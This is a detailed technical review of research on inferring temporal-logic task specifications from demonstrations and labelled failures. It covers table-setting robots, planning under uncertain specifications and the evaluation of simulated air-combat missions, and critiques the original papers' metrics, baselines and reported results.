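The abstract of the 2018 paper says that the inferred specifications were over 90% similar to the correct ones on both tasks. The 2018 poster by Shah and colleagues adds that the navigation tests reached this level with more than 10 demonstrations. The abstract of the 2023 article also says "over 90%", but its conclusion says "up to 90%", which would make 90% the best result instead of the minimum.

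For the dinner table, a formula with one invented rule scores 12/13 ≈ 0.92, and a formula with one missing rule scores 11/12 ≈ 0.92. Two invented rules lower the score to 12/14 ≈ 0.86, so a single formula that scores above 90% contains at most one mistake. An invented rule and a missing one have nearly the same effect on the score, although their consequences are very different.

A robot whose formula includes the fork rule sets the table correctly but has less freedom, because it must always place the fork before the spoon. If the fork were out of reach, the robot might wait for it when it could have placed the spoon. But a robot whose formula lacks "small plate before bowl" could put the bowl on the large plate, and the small plate would no longer fit underneath. If the formula lacks the completion clause for the mug, the robot can end the task without putting the mug on the table.

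A missing clause can lower a formula's score without changing which performances it accepts. For example, the order clauses already imply that both plates are completed, so a formula that lacks the separate completion clause for one of them accepts exactly the same performances but scores 11/12.

The score can also fall sharply for a harmless mistake. If a learner in Scenario 2 infers that waypoint 2 must come after 1, 3 and 5, it adds three clauses and scores 13/16 ≈ 0.81. If it instead omits the requirement to visit waypoint 4, it scores higher, 12/13 ≈ 0.92, even though the agent can then fail the task by skipping that waypoint.

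A better measure would compare which performances the formulas accept. One could generate many performances at random, then count the correct ones that the inferred formula rejects and the incorrect ones that it accepts. The fork rule would cause only rejections of correct table settings, while a missing rule would cause acceptances of incorrect ones. This measure would also score equivalent formulas the same. Shah and colleagues' separate counts of correct, incorrect and extra orders partly serve this purpose, since a missing order lowers the count of correct ones, but they do not cover missing clauses about completion or threats.

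For comparison with the 90%, a formula with all the basic clauses and no order rules scores 0.75 on the dinner table and 1.00 in Scenario 3. Much of the 90% therefore comes from clauses that were easy to get right, because the prior already favoured them at 4 to 1 and the demonstrations always satisfied them. On the dinner table, only the remaining 0.25 depends on finding the order.

### The reviewers' objections

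NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, accepted the 2018 paper by Shah and colleagues, but two of the three anonymous reviewers criticised the experiments. One pointed out that the paper is motivated by tasks that people can judge before they can perform them, but the tests use tasks of a different kind. The other called the experiments very weak and the set-up far too simple to show the method's value.

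The objection about simplicity is a good one, and comparison with a very basic program would have made it more precise. The program could start with every possible clause and delete each one that a demonstration breaks, without any prior or sampling. Röfer and colleagues later used this kind of method as a baseline for order rules. In Scenario 3, with random orders, the program would have left hardly any false rules after 10 demonstrations. On the full set of table settings, it would have deleted the rule "fork before spoon" at the first of the four exceptions. It would have returned the exact reference specification if every other free pair of pieces appeared in both orders at least once.

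The Bayesian method has two main advantages over the basic program: it should handle errors in the demonstrations better, and it gives probabilities. In the basic program, one mistake by a participant or one misread sensor would permanently delete a correct rule. Neither test measured these advantages. The simulated agent made no mistakes, and nobody checked whether formulas with a posterior probability of, say, 70% were correct about 70% of the time.

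The second critic also doubted that the method would scale, mistakenly arguing that it must check all candidates of one length before moving on to longer ones. The paper attributes that limitation to TempLogIn, and the Markov chain can move between formulas of any length. Scaling is still a reasonable concern because a random walk can miss the best formula in a large space, and the forest prior's failure in Scenario 1 suggests that the walk sometimes missed it in a small one.

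The reviewer who raised the mismatch with the motivating cases also objected that the experiments report only one run. The reviewer wanted conclusions based on several repetitions because people differ, and the same person does not set a table the same way each time. Repetition would have been just as useful for checking the sampler, and ten runs on the same 50 demonstrations would have taken only about 15 hours on one desktop computer.

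The third reviewer was much more favourable, judging the contribution original and significant and the experiments suitable. This reviewer asked why the three priors over orders had to be separate, when a single prior could choose each with probability one third. With such a mixture, the user would not have needed to know in advance whether the order was complete, partial or branching. The mixture would divide a formula's prior probability by at most 3, or 1.6 bits, and two demonstrations are enough to offset that if the formula has just one more clause than its rival.

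The favourable reviewer thanked Shah and colleagues for a detailed reply, but the published reviews do not include it. The 2023 article indirectly addresses some of the criticism. It adds Scenario 3, explains why the researchers chose each task, and tests the method on simulated air-combat exercises with many aircraft, where the training data include labelled failures. The table study uses the same 71 demonstrations from six people, and the article does not describe repeated runs of the sampler on them.

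## Acting on the posterior: planning with uncertain rules, 2019 to 2020

Before a robot can act on a posterior over formulas, someone has to decide what counts as doing well, because the same performance can satisfy some candidate formulas and break others. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, proposed four criteria. They also showed that a robot can plan for any of the four with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to a high reward.

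### Four ways to satisfy a belief

Each answer is a reward for a whole performance. A formula contributes +1 if the performance satisfies it and −1 if it doesn't. The four criteria differ in which formulas they count and how they weight them:

- **Most likely** counts only the most probable formula.
- **Maximum coverage** counts every formula in the posterior equally, whatever its probability.
- **Minimum regret** counts every formula in proportion to its probability.
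- **Chance constrained** starts from a risk δ that the designer accepts. The program takes formulas from the most probable downwards until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, weights these by probability and drops the rest.

The paper illustrates them with two formulas in abstract symbols, which *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* restates in terms of tableware. The strict formula, with probability 0.3, requires that the fork never be on the table, that the bowl end up there, and that the bowl stay off the table until the plate is on it. The loose formula, with probability 0.7, leaves out the rule about the plate.

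| Performance | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Bowl first | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Fork first | −1 | −2 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

Under the most likely criterion, the robot doesn't need to place the plate. Under maximum coverage and minimum regret, placing the plate first is better because it satisfies both formulas. With δ = 0.3, the loose formula alone is enough, so the chance-constrained robot doesn't need to place the plate either. With δ = 0.1, the program has to include both formulas, and the rewards are the same as for minimum regret.

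The minimum-regret reward equals 2p − 1, where p is the posterior probability that the performance is acceptable. A robot that maximises it therefore picks the performance most likely to be acceptable. "Regret" here means the average shortfall over the candidate formulas, not the worst case. Shah and colleagues consider minimum regret the natural criterion for rules inferred from demonstrations. They recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from several experts, and the other two criteria when computing time is limited and a few formulas hold most of the probability.

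Maximum coverage and minimum regret can disagree only when the formulas conflict. In one of the paper's examples, an agent moves between a few places on a small map. Two formulas, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, forbid one place, and a third, with a probability of 0.80, requires a visit to it. Maximum coverage selects behavior that satisfies the first two because it counts formulas without weighting them by probability, so the result has only a 0.20 probability of being acceptable. Minimum regret selects behavior that satisfies the third. No behavior here has more than a 0.80 probability of being acceptable, so the chance-constrained criterion cannot meet a failure limit of δ = 0.1.

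When the formulas are compatible, a robot may take extra steps to satisfy a very improbable rule, because the reward penalises unnecessary caution only for the time it takes. In the map examples, a reward loses 5% of its value with each step of delay. At that rate, placing the plate first is worth the extra step whenever the strict formula's probability is above 2.5%. At a dinner table where every piece has to be placed anyway, following an extra order rule takes no additional steps.

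The reward is also all or nothing for each formula. Breaking one clause reduces the reward as much as breaking ten, and a robot that has already broken every candidate formula gets no additional reward for setting the rest of the table.

### One reward machine for several formulas

Whether the robot should place the bowl now depends on whether the plate is already down, so it must track what each formula still requires. It does this by progression, rewriting each formula after every step into one that the remaining steps must satisfy.

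Take the strict formula. Once the plate is down, the order rule drops out, leaving "no fork, and eventually the bowl". Once the bowl is down too, only "no fork" is left. If the bowl goes down first, the formula becomes "false" and stays false. The strict formula can thus take four forms (the original, the two shorter ones and "false"), and the loose formula can take three. Pairing every form of one with every form of the other gives 4 × 3 = 12 states, but only five can occur:

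| What has happened | Strict formula now requires | Loose formula now requires | Minimum-regret reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | no fork, bowl, plate before bowl | no fork, bowl | none yet |
| Plate | no fork, bowl | no fork, bowl | none yet |
| Plate, then bowl | no fork | no fork | 1.0 |
| Bowl first | false | no fork | 0.4 |
| Fork before the bowl | false | false | −1.0 |

For instance, the strict formula cannot be complete while the loose one is false, because every performance that satisfies the strict formula also satisfies the loose one. (*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* states this implication in reverse.) The strict formula also cannot be false while the loose one still requires a bowl, because only a fork or a bowl without a plate makes the strict formula false. A fork makes both formulas false, and a bowl without a plate meets the loose formula's requirement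 for a bowl.

The program can enumerate the states without working out such relations. It starts from the original pair, tries every combination of truth values for the next step, records each new pair it reaches, and repeats this from each new pair until no more appear. In the worst case, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of formulas, but candidates from one posterior tend to share most of their clauses, which keeps the number much lower.

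The five states with their rewards form a reward machine, a finite diagram in which the current state determines the reward. Combining it with the physical state of the table gives a Markov decision process, the standard problem format in reinforcement learning. The construction works for all three 2018 templates because progressing their clauses always ends in "true", "false" or a remainder containing only "always" clauses. When only such a remainder is left, the program counts it as satisfied and gives the reward.

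Keeping the two parts separate also speeds up learning. The physical result of trying to place a plate does not depend on the formulas, so the program can use one attempt to update its estimates for every state of the reward machine. In the table-setting test, the learner that did this improved faster, and its results varied less between training runs.

### Setting the table from 30 demonstrations

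For this test, Shah and colleagues used a posterior from their 2018 dinner-table study. They chose the one inferred from 30 of the 71 demonstrations because it was the most uncertain. It contained 25 formulas, and its expected similarity to the reference specification was 85%. The reference was only the fourth most probable formula.

The 25 formulas produced a reward machine with 3,025 states. Each of the eight pieces is either in place or not, so the table has 256 possible states and the combined problem has 3,025 × 256 = 774,400. The robot chose only which piece to place next. The researchers trained the policies in simulation, where each attempt to place a piece succeeded 80% of the time, and then ran them on a UR-10 robot arm with ready-made movements. The propositions did not include the centrepiece, so the test covered only whether the robot completed the table in an acceptable order.

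The large plate, small plate and bowl must be placed in a fixed order, which leaves 8!/6 = 6,720 correct orders. Each policy set the table 20 times on the real robot and 20,000 times in simulation.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Reward machine states | Rule broken, robot (of 20) | Rule broken, simulation (of 20,000) | Distinct orders, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
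| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |

On the real robot, every policy used a different order in each of its 20 runs, so the policies differed in variety only in simulation. MIT News' *Showing robots how to do your chores* reports six mistakes in 20,000 simulated runs, while the paper's table lists three for minimum regret.

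Going from one formula to three accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The reference specification ranked fourth, so it was not among the three, yet the robot broke the reference rules in only 13 of 20,000 runs. The missing order rules must have been spread across the three formulas, so the robot followed them all by satisfying the three together, though no single formula needed to contain every rule.

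The same effect could help with the battery and the circuit board, whose rules do not fit together in one chain or forest. If one candidate has the battery rule and another has the board rule, a robot that satisfies both will install both parts before it closes the enclosure. This works only if the Markov chain has visited a candidate of each kind.

### Why the top formula missed a rule

Shah and colleagues attribute the failures of the most-likely policy to an order rule that is in the reference specification but missing from the most probable formula. They don't say which rule it is, but it can be narrowed down from their figures.

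The most probable formula had exactly one order rule, which follows from its published count of 193 states. A formula that requires all eight pieces has one state for each set of pieces that may be on the table together, plus one for failure. Without order rules, that makes 257 states. One order rule excludes the quarter of the 256 sets that have the later piece without the earlier one, leaving 192 sets and therefore 193 states. Two order rules would leave at most 161 states.

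The robot's formula probably contained only one of the reference's three order rules, "small plate before bowl", and lacked "large plate before small plate" and "large plate before bowl". The robot failed in 50.4% of the runs. If it chose at random among the placements its formula allowed, a formula with only the first rule would make it place the large plate too late in half the runs. A formula with only one of the other two rules would make it fail in 75%.

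This is surprising under the complexity-based likelihood. Leaving out one clause that all 30 demonstrations satisfy divides the score by 2³⁰, or about a billion, and leaving out two divides it by 2⁶⁰. A formula could make up for this with clauses that the reference lacks, but this one had no other order rules, and the reference already contains every available clause about completion and the centrepiece.

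Another possibility is that some demonstrations broke the missing rules. Someone may have carried the two plates as a stack and set them down together, which breaks the strict version of "until" in Shah and colleagues' paper. The number of such demonstrations needed for the shorter formula to overtake the reference depends on the violation weight ε. Under the chain-set prior, it is 11 out of 30 if ε has its printed value of about 103, four if ε is 0.01, and one if the printed expression is a logarithmic penalty.

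However, the posterior was far less decisive than these numbers would make it. It took three formulas to reach 70% of the probability and a fourth to reach 90%. The top three therefore held less than 90%, leaving more than 10% for the other 22. The reference was the most probable of those 22, so it had at least 0.4%, and the top formula cannot have been more than about 150 times as probable. With ε = 0.01, three broken demonstrations would leave the reference ahead, while four would put the shorter formula ahead by a factor of about 70,000. Only the printed ε gives a ratio in the right range, but it would mean that 11 or 12 of the 30 people put the plates down in the wrong order or together, which is hard to believe because the two plates stack.

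The most likely explanation is that the Markov chain had not converged. Under the chain-set prior, the sampler can move from the shorter formula to the reference only when its shuffled row places the large plate directly before the small plate, and it may not have reached that arrangement often enough. The most uncertain posterior was a reasonable choice for testing planning under uncertainty, but it may also have come from the run in which the sampler did worst. If so, the experiment shows that planning with several formulas can compensate for a poor search, but it is weaker evidence about how a robot should act on a correct posterior.

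### Caution and flexibility

Shah and colleagues describe the results as a trade-off between risk, creativity and computation, where creativity means the number of distinct orders. The minimum-regret policy was the safest and the least varied. It produced 1,962 distinct orders in 20,000 runs, whereas a policy that used all 6,720 correct orders equally often would produce about 6,400. The most-likely policy produced by far the most, 10,215, but at least 3,495 of them were wrong because only 6,720 correct orders exist. If it chose at random among the placements its formula allowed, about 4,700 of its orders were correct, roughly as many as under the chance-constrained policy with δ = 0.3. Planning with only the most likely formula therefore gained no useful flexibility on this task.

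Part of the difference between the other policies may come from training. The minimum-regret learner had to estimate values for many more states, and uneven estimates make a policy favour some orders over others that are equally good. The paper doesn't separate this from the effect of superfluous rules.

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* says that minimum-regret policies may over-constrain the task because they try to satisfy so many formulas. Shah (2021) instead stresses in his doctoral thesis, *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks*, that they are flexible and make few errors. Both descriptions fit the table-setting example. If a woman always puts her fork down last when demonstrating the task, a minimum-regret robot would do the same every time, even if the formula that includes this unnecessary rule had a probability of only 25%.

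If every demonstration satisfies every formula in the posterior, a robot that copied one demonstration exactly would earn the maximum reward. If the posterior also included every formula that fits, minimizing regret would mean obeying every clause that no demonstration broke. The basic clause-deleting program would return the same rules without a prior or a sampler. Copying would have produced at most 30 orders, so the 1,962 are a gain over copying, but the experiment did not test the deletion program.

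The probabilities matter when demonstrations contain mistakes or formulas conflict, and they also let a designer drop improbable rules to give the robot more freedom. According to MIT News, a designer may want to limit failures where safety is critical and allow more variety where mistakes do little harm. In its example of flexibility, a fork was hidden, so the robot set the rest of the table and added the fork once it came into view. The paper attributes this to the policy's randomness. A robot with one fixed sequence could have stopped and waited.

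### Where later work puts the uncertainty

Recent research on temporal logic planning mostly assumes that the formula is known. According to the review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a common response to noisy sensors is to plan over a distribution of possible states, such as where an exploration rover might be. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) applies Bayesian methods to a learned model of the environment for a given LTL task. In *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) allow for transitions with partly unknown probabilities.

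*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses a weakness of PUnS. Shah and colleagues assume that the labelling function is accurate, so the PUnS robot treats the state of its reward machine as certain. If a camera misjudges whether the plate is in place, the robot can be wrong about what the formulas still require. The 2026 method keeps a probability for each state and passes these probabilities to the neural network that chooses the actions. This method could be combined with a reward machine built from several formulas.

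Work on spoken or written instructions comes closer to addressing uncertainty about the rules themselves. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) turns an ambiguous sentence into a set of candidate formulas, and a clear one into a single formula. The maximum-coverage criterion needs such a set, but the PUnS construction would have to be adapted from LTL to signal temporal logic. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026), the robot maintains a joint belief about its surroundings and what would count as success, and updates it as it looks around.

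A robot can also ask for help before it acts. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) translates an instruction into one LTL formula, with a statistical guarantee on how often the translation is correct, and asks for help when it is too uncertain. In one test, consulting a second language model first reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%. Asking makes most sense when the candidate formulas conflict, because no plan can satisfy them all. When they are compatible, the robot can hedge without taking anyone's time, but it never learns which precautions were unnecessary.

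## Learning from labelled failures, 2019 to 2023

A robot can use labelled failures to identify which of its candidate formulas are too loose. Shah and colleagues' 2018 model learned only from acceptable demonstrations. Members of the same group later built two models that also learn from failures, and tested both on the same set of simulated air battles.

### Explaining how two sets of plans differ

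Kim, Muise and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations*, describe the difference between two sets of plans with an LTL formula that holds on the traces in one set and fails on the traces in the other. A formula's accuracy is the share of traces that it classifies correctly.

They use seven templates:

| Template | Meaning |
|---|---|
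| Global | p is true throughout |
| Eventuality | p becomes true at some point |
| At most once | p is true during one unbroken stretch at most |
| Stability | p becomes true and then stays true |
| Until | p stays true until q becomes true |
| Response | whenever p is true, q follows later |
| Precedence | if p happens, q has happened before it |

A formula can join many clauses with "and", but all of them must come from the same template. Even with this restriction, 20 propositions and a template with two blanks give 2⁴⁰⁰ formulas. The 2018 model has fewer templates but can mix them.

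The prior lets a designer give more weight to certain templates or propositions. It also lowers a formula's probability by a constant factor for each additional clause, which favours short formulas. The likelihood of a trace is 0.99 if the formula classifies it correctly and 0.01 if it doesn't, whatever the formula's length. This is the complexity-independent likelihood, applied to failures as well as successes. Misclassifying one trace divides a formula's score by 99 but doesn't rule the formula out, so the method can tolerate wrong labels.

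The sampler uses Metropolis-Hastings. In 80% of its steps, it proposes adding or removing one clause. In the other 20%, it draws a new formula from the prior, and only these restarts can change the template. They also give the sampler a way to leave a formula that every small change would make worse, which the 2018 sampler lacked.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on six standard planning problems, each in three sizes, with 20 randomly generated reference formulas per size. For each formula, a planner produced 20 plans that satisfied it and 20 that broke it. After 2,000 samples, which took less than five seconds, the average accuracy was between 0.94 and 1.00 for every problem size.

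The method in Neider and Gavran's *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018) did much worse within its five-minute limit, running out of time in 202 of the 360 tests. It has no templates and uses a logic solver to find the smallest formula that separates the two sets perfectly. When Kim and colleagues swapped 10% or more of the traces between the sets, it never found a formula, since a perfect one may no longer exist. Their own method still averaged above 0.9 on the original labels with a quarter of the traces swapped.

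Other researchers have since made the solver approach more tolerant of error. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) accepts formulas whose error stays below a chosen limit, and notes that fitting noisy data perfectly often requires an overly complicated formula. By 2025, three separate research communities were working on the problem, according to *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025).

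High accuracy in these tests is weak evidence that a method has found the right rule. The best of 2,000 randomly picked formulas had an average accuracy of at least 0.93 in 16 of the 18 problem sizes. Kim and colleagues' method also returned many formulas, 114.5 on average in the most extreme case. The list almost always included the reference formula, but someone who wants to know the rule still has to pick it out. Kim and colleagues see the variety as useful to a person who wants an explanation.

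### Scoring a failure

Shah and colleagues extended the 2018 model to failures by reusing its counting argument. All but one of the 2ᴺ combinations of truth values break a formula with N clauses, so it rejects M(2ᴺ − 1)/2ᴺ of the M possible performances. A failure picked at random from these has probability 2ᴺ/(2ᴺ − 1) divided by M, and M cancels as before. The score for a labelled failure is then

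- 2ᴺ/(2ᴺ − 1) if the formula rejects it
- ε, the violation weight, if the formula accepts it

The empty formula accepts everything, so only the second case applies to it, which avoids the division by zero in the first case.

| Clauses in the formula | Score for a success it accepts | Score for a failure it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.001 |

Failures slightly favour shorter formulas, because a short formula rejects fewer performances and so makes each particular failure more probable. This effect almost vanishes beyond a few clauses. One success favours an eleven-clause formula over a ten-clause one by a factor of 2, and about 1,400 failures would be needed to cancel it. Shah and colleagues note that for long formulas, this score hardly differs from the complexity-independent one.

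A failure removes the formulas that accept it and leaves the ranking of the others almost unchanged. After the woman's three demonstrations in her usual order, her real rules, which require only the plate before the bowl, had a posterior probability of 1.3%, against 96% for the full order. The robot then sees a failure with the order bowl, plate, fork. With a very small ε, this eliminates the three candidates that don't require the plate before the bowl. The full order rises to 98.6% and her real rules to 1.4%. The failure confirms that the plate must come before the bowl, but it doesn't help distinguish her habit of placing the fork last from a rule.

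Kim and colleagues' model would make the opposite mistake on the same four traces. The single clause "plate before bowl" separates the traces perfectly, and the prior penalises adding to it. That clause is a good explanation of what went wrong, but it is far too loose as a set of rules for the task, since their version of precedence would accept even an empty table.

The random-failure assumption is also unrealistic. People who fail at a task often get most of it right, and these near misses are the most informative failures. If someone sets a table correctly except for placing the bowl and the plate in the wrong order, the mistake points to one clause. If they get the whole table wrong, nearly every formula rejects it, so the robot learns very little.

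The printed value of ε is a bigger problem for failures than for successes. The published expression gives 72 for the air-combat study. Taken literally, this means a formula would score 72 for wrongly accepting a failure and about 1 for correctly rejecting it. The good fit to the labels in that study makes the literal value less plausible but does not rule it out, because a clause that fits all the successes can gain enough from them to outweigh what it loses by rejecting a few failures.

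### Twenty-four simulated missions

Large-force exercises are mock air battles for training military pilots. Afterwards, a mission commander reviews what dozens of aircraft did and decides whether the mission met its objectives. Craven, Oden and colleagues (2019), from Lockheed Martin and MIT, wanted a program to help with that review. In *Man-Machine Interoperation in Training for Large Force Exercise Air Missions*, they simulated missions with 18 friendly aircraft: eight escort fighters, eight aircraft for attacking air defences, and two strike aircraft that had to bomb a ground target within a set time window.

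The team wrote 12 versions of the mission with the help of an experienced commander. In one version the bombs hit the wrong target, and in another more than half of the escorts were lost. They meant to run each version twice, but ran one of them three times and another only once by mistake. An F-22 pilot who had served as mission commander at Red Flag, a large US Air Force exercise, then watched all 24 missions and judged each objective. Craven and colleagues dropped one objective, the suppression of enemy air defences, because they could not extract the relevant facts accurately from the simulation. That left three:

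- gain and maintain air superiority
- destroy the assigned target within the time window
- lose no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft

Experts also helped choose 11 propositions. Five were candidates for "always" clauses: friendly losses below 25%, below 50% and below 75%, no strike aircraft fired upon, and none shot down. The other six were candidates for completion: 50%, 75% and 100% of enemy aircraft shot down, the strike aircraft in their on-target phase, their last weapon released, and the assigned target hit. The program predicted that a mission had met an objective if the formulas that the mission satisfied together had at least half of the posterior probability.

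Shah and colleagues compared the Bayesian model with two kinds of neural network. Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time, while transformers can relate all the steps directly to each other. The researchers trained each method on 18 missions and tested it on the other six, doing this four times in all so that each mission was used for testing once. The table shows weighted F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for "achieved" and "failed", weighted by how common each label is.

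| Method | Air superiority | Target | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks (all four versions) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Transformer also trained to identify mission phases | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian model, chain-set prior | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Bayesian model, forest prior | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

The recurrent networks were a weak comparison because they gave the same answer for every mission. Their score of 0.53 is what a model gets by always answering "achieved" when 16 of 24 missions achieved the objective. The transformer beat the Bayesian model on two of the three objectives. It was ahead by four or five missions on air superiority and by about one on the target, and behind by about one on losses.

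Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude in 2023 that their model agreed with the expert more closely than supervised learning techniques did. The same sentence appears in their 2021 preprint, where it was accurate because they compared the model only with recurrent networks. They added the transformer in the 2023 article but kept the sentence. In the discussion section, they more carefully call the two methods equivalent when the training data include failures.

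Craven and colleagues also report the Bayesian model's accuracy on the same test. For each objective, only one breakdown of the missions into successes and failures fits both the accuracy and the F1 score, so the results can be given more clearly as mission counts.

| Objective | Correct if always "achieved" | Correct on held-out missions | Successes recognised | Failures detected | Correct on the data used for fitting |
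|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air superiority | 16 | 16 | 11 of 16 | 5 of 8 | 23 |
| Target | 16 | 17 | 12 of 16 | 5 of 8 | 22 |
| Losses | 15 | 21 | 12 of 15 | 9 of 9 | 23 |

On air superiority, the model detected some failures but made as many mistakes as a program that always answers "achieved". It was clearly better than that program only on losses, where all three of its mistakes were successes that it rejected, the kind of error to expect from over-constrained formulas.

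The last column corresponds to the F1 scores above 0.9 (0.959, 0.918 and 0.959) in both versions of the later article. These scores come from training on all 24 missions and classifying the same 24, so they measure how well the formulas fit, not how well they predict. Craven and colleagues put these fitted accuracies in a table next to held-out accuracies for the recurrent networks. They mention the difference in the table's caption, but not in the abstract, where they quote accuracies of 0.92 to 0.96.

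Even the held-out results may be too favourable, including those for the neural networks. Nearly every version of the mission was run twice, and with a random split, the other run of a test mission's version has a 78% chance of being in the training set. None of the papers mentions keeping the two runs together. Holding out whole versions would have better tested how the methods handle a new kind of mission.

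### Training on successes alone

The Bayesian model has a stronger case when there are no failures to learn from. For each objective, Shah and colleagues trained it and the transformer on 80% of the successes, then tested both on the remaining successes and all the failures. The transformer answered "achieved" every time and detected no failures. The Bayesian model detected 63% of them for air superiority, 100% for the target and 63% for losses. (The last figure can't be exact for a single test, since five or six of the nine failures would be 56% or 67%.)

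The published F1 scores obscure the Bayesian model's advantage. For air superiority, the transformer scores 0.50 and the Bayesian model 0.44. The table lists these as weighted scores, but 0.50 is the transformer's ordinary F1 score for the label "achieved" on a test with four successes and eight failures. Weighting both labels as in the earlier comparison gives 0.17 for the transformer and 0.59 for the Bayesian model.

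For both air superiority and the target, the Bayesian model recognised only two of four held-out successes. Its failure detection rate means little on its own, because a program that rejected every mission would detect every failure. Such a program would classify 8 of the 12 missions correctly in either case, whereas the Bayesian model classified 10 correctly for the target and 7 for air superiority.

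The transformer was also a weak baseline in this test, because an ordinary classifier trained only on examples labelled "achieved" is never penalized for always giving that answer. A fairer comparison would have been with a method designed to learn from a single class, such as an anomaly detector or the basic clause-deleting program. Shah and colleagues tried neither, so the result is good evidence for learning a strict description of success, but it does not show that Bayesian inference was necessary.

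### The formulas and the commander's objectives

One advantage of an LTL formula over a neural network is that the commander can read it. Shah and colleagues trained with the chain-set prior on all 24 missions and list the conditions in the most probable formula for each objective. The table sorts these conditions by whether they belong to the objective as stated, which for air superiority is partly a matter of judgement.

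| Stated objective | Conditions that belong to it | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gain and maintain air superiority | Friendly losses below 25%; strike aircraft never fired upon or shot down; 75% of enemy fighters shot down; half of them shot down before the strike aircraft release their weapons | Strike aircraft reach their on-target phase; they release their weapons |
| Destroy the assigned target within the time window | Assigned target hit; strike aircraft reach their on-target phase; they release their weapons | Friendly losses below 50%; strike aircraft never shot down; all enemy aircraft shot down, and before the window closes |
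| Lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft | Friendly losses below 25% | Strike aircraft never fired upon; never shot down; 75% of enemy aircraft shot down; strike aircraft reach their on-target phase; they release their weapons |

The formula for the target includes the most important condition, that the bombs hit the right place. It does not require the hit to fall within the time window, which is half of the objective. No proposition in the list covers a hit within the window, so the program could not express this requirement directly. The formula also requires destroying every enemy aircraft, which Shah and colleagues call unnecessary.

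The objective about losses is the best test because one of the available clauses expresses it completely. With 18 aircraft, the limit is four losses. The program found that clause but also added five unrelated conditions. Shah and colleagues explain that these often occurred in missions that met the objective. When a mission goes well, the strike aircraft tend to get through and the enemy tends to lose, and when it goes badly, many things go wrong together. The failed missions therefore gave the program little evidence to distinguish the loss limit from the other conditions.

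The likelihood made this problem worse because it could favour a longer formula over a more accurate one. If the commander applied the 25% limit literally, the single clause would classify all 24 missions correctly, whereas the longer formula made one mistake. Its F1 score of 0.959 implies that it rejected a mission the commander passed. Counting one clause per condition, the longer formula has six clauses and gains 6 × 14 = 84 doublings in likelihood from the successes it accepts, while the single clause gains 15. The nine failures favour the single clause by a factor of about 440, or nine doublings. With ε = 0.01, the longer formula is still ahead by a factor of more than 2⁵³.

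Reading ε as a logarithmic penalty would reverse this result, because it would penalize the longer formula by a factor of 2^104 for the one success it rejects. The study therefore probably did not use that penalty either, unless the sampler missed the better formula or the commander's labels did not follow the stated limit.

Once failures are available, there is less reason to prefer strict formulas, because an empty formula cannot explain a failure. Kim and colleagues preferred short formulas and tested their program on the same missions, using 15 propositions and only the air superiority objective. Within a second, it found ten formulas that each classified 23 of the 24 missions correctly. One of them has just two clauses: friendly losses stay below 25%, and nobody fires on the strike aircraft. Shah and colleagues' formula for this objective also classified 23 missions correctly, but it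 has at least seven clauses.

None of the ten short formulas was perfect. After talking to the expert, Kim and colleagues found that the correct formula needed clauses from different templates, which their model cannot combine. The 2018 model can combine them, so a natural next experiment would have been to use its templates with a prior that penalises length. Such a model could still leave out a real rule if none of the failures broke it.

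Craven and colleagues point out that a user can read the superfluous conditions and delete them. This works well for the loss limit, because the commander had stated the objective in advance and can recognise what does not belong. It is harder for air superiority, because nobody had written down exactly what the term requires, which was the reason for learning it from the expert's judgements.

Superfluous conditions do more harm in the air-combat task than in the table-setting task, because the air-combat formulas are meant for judging missions. If the strike aircraft turned back without dropping their bombs and every aircraft returned safely, the mission would still count under the inferred formula as having failed to keep its losses below 25%.

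## Choosing what to ask and where to demonstrate, from 2020

More demonstrations can make a learner more certain but less accurate, as the woman's five identical table settings did under the complexity-based likelihood. Entropy measures how spread out a posterior is. It is 0 bits if one formula has all the probability and 1 bit if two formulas have half each. Between her first and fifth demonstrations, entropy fell from 1.86 bits to 0.03, while the average similarity to her real rules fell from 0.74 to 0.71.

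In a simulation for *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Ankit Shah, Samir Wadhwania and Julie Shah also found that a program that learned from demonstrations alone ended with low entropy but low similarity to the reference. They suggest that identical demonstrations cause a kind of confirmation bias, because each one raises the probability of an over-constrained formula. To counter this, they have the robot perform the task in a way that may or may not be acceptable, given what it has learned, and the teacher says whether it was.

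### The performance closest to 50%

The robot looks for the performance whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 50%, a rule called uncertainty sampling. The reward machine for minimum-regret planning already contains these probabilities, with a reward of 0 corresponding to 50%.

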